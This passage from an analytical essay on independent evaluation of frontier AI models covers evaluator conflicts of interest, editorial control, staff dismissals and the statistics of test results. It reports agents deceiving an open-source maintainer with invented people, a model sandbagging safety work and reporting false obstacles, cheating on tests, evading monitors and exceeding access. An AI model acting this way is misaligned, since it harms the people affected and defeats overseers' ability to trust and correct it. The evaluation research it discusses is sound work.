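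Evaluators and developers also draw on the same small pool of people. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research center, Constellation, alongside some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers. An evaluator who socializes with a company's engineers, or might later apply for a job there, will probably find their explanations a little easier to believe.

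Excluding every evaluator with ties to the AI industry would be a mistake. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. An evaluator with no friends in the industry might also not know which experiments are easy to get wrong. METR already struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and a stricter rule would make hiring harder. Under its policy, METR instead weighs the skills it needs against potential bias.

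### Anthropic's money and METR's

Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator directly. When it announced the partnership with Accenture and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, on September 18, 2026, it said it was doing so because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. That sum is the cost of a whole new line of business, not Faculty's fee.

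Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic says their offerings under that partnership include AI agents that help citizens navigate government services. If Faculty found that Claude agents couldn't be trusted with citizens' records, the finding would undermine something its parent company sells. NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation work addressed the potential conflict.

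Accenture sells Claude, which gives it a conflict of interest. Anthropic presents the firm's commercial experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. Accenture also has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, whereas METR would have nowhere else to study Claude before its release. These are fair points, but they don't remove the conflict, and Anthropic could have found the same experience in a consulting firm that doesn't sell Claude.

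On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". It had over 200 signatures by October. In the passage AFP quotes, the letter sets three minimum conditions for an organization that evaluates frontier AI companies:

- They should not own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with them.
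- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

On a plain reading of the letter, Accenture fails the condition on other business. The letter doesn't forbid payment, and a fixed annual fee would meet its condition on payment because the fee doesn't depend on that year's findings. But the findings might still affect whether the company renews the contract. Five years of funding that the company can't cancel would therefore protect an evaluator much better than five one-year contracts at the same price.

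METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the commitments may cover several years, but they show that an evaluator can raise substantial funding without taking money from the companies it evaluates. The amount is still modest by the industry's standards. Accenture alone expects to spend at least 14 times as much on its evaluation work with Anthropic over five years.

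METR does accept free use of the companies' models, as it did for the otherwise unpaid Hugging Face investigation. Free use is a weaker inducement than a fee because it can't pay salaries, but if a company withdrew it, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less. Some critics also think METR's rule on payment doesn't address the main problem. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence of independence, but METR could still have treated Anthropic more gently on questions where the evidence was less clear.

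An assessor that hopes the company it assesses will buy it has a strong reason to please that company. thezvi cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which is good evidence that it wasn't working towards a sale.

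### From a finding to a published report

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells Apollo Research's embedded team that a monitor was down for a weekend while a model was training. If Apollo considers this important and wants to publish it, it first needs stronger evidence than the conversation.

Under the terms that Apollo published in November 2026, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless it establishes the finding independently or gets an attestation, a formal confirmation from OpenAI. There are then three possible outcomes:

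1. Apollo finds a gap in the monitor's records, and can report the failure on that evidence.
2. OpenAI attests that the monitor was down, and Apollo can report that.
3. Apollo finds no record and OpenAI declines to attest. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers sometimes repeat rumors or misremember dates, and a false claim in an official assessment would be hard to retract. OpenAI also can't keep its refusal to make an attestation completely secret. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined an attestation about monitoring can't tell whether the monitor failed for a weekend or a month, or whether the engineer was wrong.

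Requesting the attestation may also identify the source, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and perhaps only four people knew about that weekend. An engineer who realizes this beforehand may decide not to mention the monitor at all. Apollo's report would then contain no redaction or refused attestation to show readers that something is missing.

The company then comments on the draft. Evaluators have good reason to want these comments because they catch mistakes, but a company has much more reason to correct errors that make it look bad than errors that make it look good. Suppose a draft has five errors of each kind, and the company points out four of the harmful ones and none of the favorable ones. The final report is more accurate, with six errors instead of ten, but five of those six favor the company, even though every correction was right. An evaluator can reduce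 this effect by also having someone with the opposite interest read the draft, or by publishing the company's comments.

A company's feedback can change more than the facts in an evaluator's report. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, Tom's Guide reports. METR approved the final text, so it could refuse any change. The harder decisions would be about small changes, such as replacing "serious" with "notable", which may not seem worth a dispute when METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation on the next model.

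OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. This is a real protection, since the public would at least know that something was missing and how much it mattered. But the word "simply" still allows OpenAI to request the redaction of evidence that is both confidential and unfavorable. For example, if a log shows both that a monitor was down and how the monitor works, OpenAI could honestly call it confidential while also wanting to hide the failure.

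A company may also want time to fix a fault before anyone reads about it. If a report explains how to get past a monitor, an attacker or a badly behaved model could use it. METR and Redwood published the flaws they had found in OpenAI's monitoring on October 22, ten weeks after their visit ended. Computer security has a long-standing convention that a researcher who finds a flaw commonly gives the manufacturer 90 days and then publishes, whether or not the flaw is fixed. This gives the company time to protect its users without letting it delay publication indefinitely.

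Some findings won't be published, however the earlier stages go. thezvi notes that Transluce won't be able to publish results about internal-only models. If OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on ChatGPT's models but badly on a model that only its researchers use, the public would hear only about the good results. Apollo has better terms and will publish two reports, each setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations.

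### The negotiations over editorial control

In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. The following month, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, one of them said.

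The companies' main worry was that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer would protect secrets but could rule out the private interviews that METR wants. Any ban on working at two companies can't have applied to whole organizations, because METR signed agreements with both.

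Neither company denied the report outright. Anthropic said the description didn't accurately characterize all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

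In its reply, Anthropic acknowledges that it has editorial control over new evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had said a month before. Probation is reasonable for a firm that has never handled a developer's secrets. But Anthropic decides when probation ends, so it could promote the evaluators it finds agreeable and keep a difficult one waiting. A published limit on probation, such as one report or six months, would remove most of the suspicion that it might do this.

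OpenAI's reply leaves room for another kind of control over publication. Reuters saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An embedded evaluator learns almost everything from confidential sources, so if the contract defines "confidential information" broadly, the company can veto nearly every fact in a report without having approval rights over the full text. The company's control therefore depends largely on that definition and on whether someone else can rule on a disputed redaction.

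Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its account of the talks, so it is uncertain who asked for what, but the companies' own replies show that neither had offered unrestricted publication to everyone. Reuters notes that ordinary technology contracts contain similar clauses, but customers in those contracts don't cite their suppliers' reports as evidence that the public is safe.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

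Around the start of October, during these talks, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who would later object to its November agreements. OpenAI said that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, but did not say what any of the three had done.

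Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

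According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers say that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

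Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. She too finds OpenAI's reasons unconvincing.

OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information "went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group", in KJZZ's paraphrase. This implies that their work with the group was part of the complaint, and the two sides seem to agree on that. They still dispute whether anyone passed on information without permission, whether OpenAI told the researchers what they had done wrong, and whether their views on safety influenced the decision. METR, which would know what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

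Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but accepts that a company with good grounds for firing someone might have legal and ethical reasons not to publish those grounds. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employer can punish a real breach of the rules that it would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

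The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if they were fully justified. CNBC reports that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He has a stake in the matter and was relaying what others had told him. But employees who don't know why OpenAI fired three of their colleagues have good reason to say less to the next evaluator, who may then conclude in good faith that nobody had raised a concern.

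In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to embed outside assessors and to set out clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks later. The November agreements also made the rules on contact clearer, though probably not in the way the researchers had intended, because they let some assessors talk only to employees OpenAI had approved.

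### Auditors and bank examiners

Financial auditing shows how far rules can protect an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates. A company listed on an American stock exchange chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt.

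Congress responded in 2002 with a law that bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The law requires independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, to hire the auditor. Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client, and a public board inspects audit firms and can punish them. Under comparable rules, Accenture probably could not evaluate Claude while running a joint business group with Anthropic.

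The board can inspect an audit because detailed standards exist for accounts and audits. Embedded evaluation has no equivalent standards yet, as Anthropic says. A regulator could check whether an AI evaluator had declared its conflicts and kept its records, but would find it much harder to decide whether four days with a model were enough.

Bank examiners are public officials, so the bank doesn't choose them, can't refuse them its records and can't threaten them with the loss of a contract. In the United States, bank fees fund much of this supervision, but they go to the agency and don't depend on what an examiner finds. This removes most of the pressures an AI evaluator faces. Examiners can still leave for better-paid jobs at banks, although senior ones have to wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. A government that wanted AI examiners would have to compete for them with AI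 companies, which already offer more than METR can afford.

Bank examination is also a poor guide to informing the public, because examiners' findings are normally confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it that its depositors couldn't read. Secrecy makes some sense for a bank, since a bad rating could start a run. An AI model doesn't fail because people hear bad news about it, so there is less reason to keep conclusions about it secret, as long as the published version leaves out details that would help an attacker or a rival.

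The table compares these two arrangements with METR's and with the pooled funding that Anthropic favors in the long term.

| Arrangement | What it would cure | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator raises its own money | Dependence on the company's fees | The company chooses whom to admit and on what terms; donors may have interests of their own |
| Developers pay into a pool, and an independent body assigns evaluators | Choice by the company, and fear of losing its next contract | Limits on access, movement of staff, and the company's control of the report |
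| The company pays an auditor under a public regulator | Most conflicts from other business, and some from movement of staff | Payment by the company; the lack of technical standards to enforce |
| Public officials examine the company | Choice, payment, and dependence on the company for access | Movement of staff to better-paid jobs; secrecy, unless the law requires publication |

AI companies could adopt a rule from financial auditing now. When a listed American company dismisses its auditor, it must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements, and the auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Anthropic and OpenAI could promise to follow the same rule whenever they drop an evaluator or decline to renew its access. This wouldn't reveal trade secrets, and the companies would find it much harder to drop an evaluator for writing something they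 dislike.

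## What test results can and cannot show

Tests can show that an agent will do something but not that it never will, even when the evaluator has full access and no conflicts of interest. If an agent turns off logging during a test, the evaluator knows that it can do this and will in at least one situation. If the agent leaves logging on in every run, the evaluator knows only that it did so in those runs, with those instructions and tools.

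A clean result supports stronger conclusions when the test has more runs and when those runs closely resemble real use. The effect of the number of runs is simple to work out, but it is harder to judge how closely the runs resemble real use.

### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and no run affects another. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

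p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when a test has found no failures. The next table shows this bound applied to a model that people use a million times.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

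Three hundred test runs without a failure can't rule out a rate of 10,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. If each run could use 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for its simulated network attack in April 2026, the tests could use 30 trillion tokens in total.

After 300 clean runs, the true rate may well be zero, so the bound shouldn't be read as an estimate. Someone with other good reasons to trust the model can reasonably believe the rate is far below 1%, but that confidence comes from those other reasons, and an evaluator should state them.

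A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs. A developer that retrains the model until it passes those runs still needs new ones to bring the bound back to 1%, because the training may have fixed only the behavior in the original 300.

### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 runs in all. Each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour.

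According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer of the project to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

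Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. The calculation uses the ten runs rather than the 19 actions because several actions by one agent in one run aren't separate trials.

The average hides large differences between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
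|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The five models without an incident averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that had incidents at the same rate as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without one. The figures are decent evidence that the five did better as a group, but very weak evidence about any one of them.

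All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Runs that share this mistake are likely to go wrong together. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

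The runs weren't typical of real use either. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. It also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. Customers who use Mythos 5 for ordinary tasks with the filters on, such as tidying a spreadsheet, shouldn't expect it to invent a person on GitHub in one run in five.

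The setup alone doesn't explain the result, because some agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says the behavior was possible and sustained, but it can't yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The incident therefore proves that the agent could do these things, but it is less clear whether the agent would knowingly do them to real people.

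### When the tester doesn't get the model's best

A low score may only reflect poor elicitation, and OpenAI measured a case of this with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety and alignment tasks, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself.

The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden scoring list when the description presented a task as work on AI capabilities, but only about 10% when it presented the task as safety research. Mowshowitz quotes these results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post on his thezvi blog, along with Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, who said that telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Williams saw no evidence that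 the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model finds such tasks suspicious and doesn't want to refuse openly.

Whatever the explanation, a tester who used only the safety wording would have measured less than two-thirds of what the model could do. The tester would also have had little warning, because in most sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it.

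Testers can reduce this problem by varying the wording and tools, giving the model more attempts and reporting the best performance. This takes time, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another group that tests AI models, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A score from a short test is best read as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. A company that treats it as a maximum needs a reason to think that nobody with more time or money will get better performance from the model.

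### When the model cheats

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR estimates the time horizon by giving the model tasks of different lengths. If the model finishes nearly all of them, METR has to extrapolate beyond the tasks it has.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon before the model's release. It calculated the time horizon in three ways but couldn't get a figure it trusted (METR, 2026). Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR was going to use. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

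| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several of the most informative long tasks have no data left |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Not given | Finding the answer key isn't the skill the task is meant to measure |

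The middle method's interval runs from under two working days to over five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread to a scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but anyone who cites it as an outside measurement should know that METR's own measurement had failed and that OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores.

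The evaluation did produce evidence about control, because Sol repeatedly broke the rules of a task to get a better score. This matters to anyone who plans to let it work on a long task unsupervised. But the rate METR detected may not apply elsewhere, since METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats.

### From the test to real work

A model may behave better or worse in real use than in tests. In the study where some OpenAI models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, the models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use. The tests were therefore better at ranking models than at predicting how often each would misbehave. That is enough for a developer to choose between two versions of a model, but not to support a safety case claiming that an agent will ignore a warning less than once in 10,000 tasks.

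Some failures come from combinations that a tester is unlikely to think of. OpenAI describes a user who told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include a monitoring system's notifications and disabled security alerts. The request and the alerts were both ordinary, but even a company with thousands of tests might not have one that combined them. OpenAI concedes that nobody can put a model in every possible situation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it is "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the settings where testers obtained them.

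If a model can detect that it is being tested, a test that finds no problems may show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

### Groups of agents

A test of one agent can miss what happens when thousands work at once. Suppose one agent in 100,000 would set up an unauthorized message board. Testers would probably not see this in a few thousand runs, but a company running 30,000 agents would have a 26% chance of at least one such board.

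Other agents may then join in. One agent set up the board that led to the Hugging Face attack, and about 1,200 eventually used it, most of whom never had to come up with the idea. To predict this, a tester would need to know how readily an agent joins something others have started, but an agent tested alone never faces that choice. The Mythos 5 agents that reused another agent's accounts raise the same problem.

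OpenAI reports in its GPT-6.2 system cards that it now tests whether its agents carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. This is a sensible response to the attack, but it covers only one part of group behavior. A thousand agents can also divide up work and persuade each other in ways that a test of single requests doesn't capture. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that "it's a mess" and that sources of variation increase as testing moves from a model to a system and then to many agents.

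### Models that change after the test

Developers release new versions faster than outsiders can test each one from scratch, so evaluators sometimes apply their conclusions about one model to the next. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that small further advances on such models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves without permission. When OpenAI made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for changes in the model's architecture, its training incentives and what it had the means to do, and found none that mattered for these risks. It also estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), which was in line with the trend.

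This is a reasonable way to save effort if the steps really are small. An outsider can usually learn about changes in architecture or training only from the developer, so the method also depends on the developer's candor.

Test results for one model may not hold for its successor. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also found that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and adjusted what they refuse. An evaluator who assumed that GPT-6.2 Astra would behave like its predecessor would have overestimated how far people could rely on its reports and written reasoning.

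### What a clean result is worth

More runs don't help if the test can't detect the fault. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the test would catch such a fault 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If the test would catch it 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. The value of a clean result depends on this catch rate, which companies rarely know.

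Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an alignment test is reliable. Testers can check whether the model is capable of fooling the test, or they can plant misbehavior in similar models and see whether the test finds it. Redwood argues that neither approach yet provides strong support for current tests. A model that seems bad at fooling tests may have performed below its ability, as Astra did on safety tasks, and planted misbehavior may be easier to find than misbehavior that arose by accident in training.

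METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. There is some reason for this concern. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

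Even if both visible faults and their absence are grounds for concern, evidence could still reassure METR, because testers can look beyond the model's behavior in the test. They can plant faults to measure how often they catch them, and they can examine what training rewarded. If the catch rate stays high while the number of faults they find falls, the model has probably improved. METR says that a traditional test before release can't establish this, because evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

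Evaluators are fairly open about how little their results can guarantee. METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation of Sol as robust oversight that the public can rely on. It also acknowledges that even the much deeper assessments it proposed in October 2026 would not assure safety. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She finds it hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark learned to game it during training.

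The lack of criticism in a published report is also weak evidence that there was nothing to criticize. When METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices are reasonable for a pilot, but a reader who sees no criticism of a company can't tell whether METR looked and found nothing or had a concern it couldn't prove.

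### What imperfect tests have found

Testing is still useful because it can find problems without proving a model safe. Outsiders have repeatedly found problems that the developers had missed. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring discovered several new vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to METR. METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Both companies had built these safeguards themselves and had good reason to want them to work.

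AISI's 122 runs are a poor basis for a failure rate, but in them AISI saw a model target real people with this kind of deception for the first time, and it hadn't expected behavior so severe. On the day AISI published its findings, a second independent tester disclosed cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to compromise outside systems (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder. A skeptic could attribute any one of these incidents to a badly designed test, but it is hard to explain them all that way.

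Test results can also support some reassuring conclusions. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't pursuing any very long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, but that it is hard to tell at any given time whether they are enough.

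### Closing the gap between tests and use

The most direct way to find out how a model behaves in real work is to examine records of that work. A developer may have a million transcripts from its own agents, far more than any tester could produce. Suppose a monitor checks n independent transcripts and finds no serious misbehavior. If the monitor would catch a fraction c of cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(cn), instead of the 3/n that applies when every case would be caught. With a million transcripts and a monitor that catches half of all cases, the bound is 6 in a million, which is lower than any practical test before release could establish.

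This evidence is available only after the company has started using the model, so it can't replace earlier tests. It also reflects the work of the company's own staff, and OpenAI acknowledges that findings from its researchers' use may not apply to other customers. OpenAI also acknowledges that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company can't learn what the model would have done next.

OpenAI tries to get some of the realism earlier through what it calls deployment simulation. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and a record of what the real tools returned. Because every model starts from the same situation, OpenAI can compare them more fairly than by observing each with different users. The weakness is that the imitated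 responses can contain inconsistencies that real tools wouldn't produce, and these may change how the model behaves.

Testers can search for failures too rare for either method to find. OpenAI gives AI agents a large computing budget to look for situations where a model misbehaves. The agents change the task, watch what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user.

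The 3/n bound doesn't apply to such a search, because the auditors choose situations that are likely to cause trouble. A failure in one of 50 attempts doesn't mean 2% of customers will see it. Finding no failures in 50 attempts is stronger evidence than 50 ordinary clean runs, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the auditors are, which testers can check by planting faults for them to find.

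Investigators can learn a lot from a single serious failure if they get the kind of access that METR has proposed. If AISI's investigators could rerun the Mythos 5 agent with a correct prompt, with the filters on, and with an explicit ban on contacting strangers, they could find out which of these changes would have kept it from deceiving the maintainer. They would need perhaps a few dozen runs for each change, since studying a behavior that appears in a fifth of runs doesn't require 300,000.

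## What obliges a company to accept a check and act on it

A company normally decides whether to allow outside testing of its model and what to do if a test finds a serious fault. How far a pledge or a law changes this depends on who must undergo evaluation, who picks the evaluator, what the evaluator examines, who reads the result, and what happens after a bad result.

### Reporting, certifying and stopping

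Suppose an outside team runs an agent 1,000 times, and the agent hides something from its monitor in 20 of them. An evaluator reports the 20 cases, along with the tasks and tools, and leaves readers to decide whether 2% is too high.

An auditor compares the result with a requirement. If the requirement allows at most 1%, the auditor refuses to certify the monitor. An auditor who has no agreed requirement to apply is doing an evaluator's job. Refusing to certify matters only if something depends on the certificate, for example if an insurer won't cover the company without one, or a law forbids the sale of uncertified models.

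A regulator with the necessary legal power can forbid a release, and a company that goes ahead anyway breaks the law. The regulator still needs someone to run the tests, and its reasons must hold up if the company challenges the decision in court.

Reports from METR, Apollo Research and AISI can embarrass a company and give a careful executive good grounds for a delay, but the executive is free to ignore them.

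### Promises to governments

In July 2023, the Biden administration published voluntary commitments by a group of companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The commitments included internal and external security testing, and more companies joined later. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some explicitly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

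Anthropic kept inviting outside testers, and its silence wasn't a breach. But the episode shows that a signed commitment guarantees little once the government that obtained it leaves office. FedScoop also cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that found some progress on red teaming after a year, but less on public reporting of what the systems could do.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company was to set its own thresholds, so how strict the promise was depended on the company's safety framework.

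Trump's administration began with a voluntary scheme of its own. A June 2026 order lets developers give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day review window before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline but would not say whether they would publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in to rules they hadn't seen.

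### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or getting into systems they have no business in.
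2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

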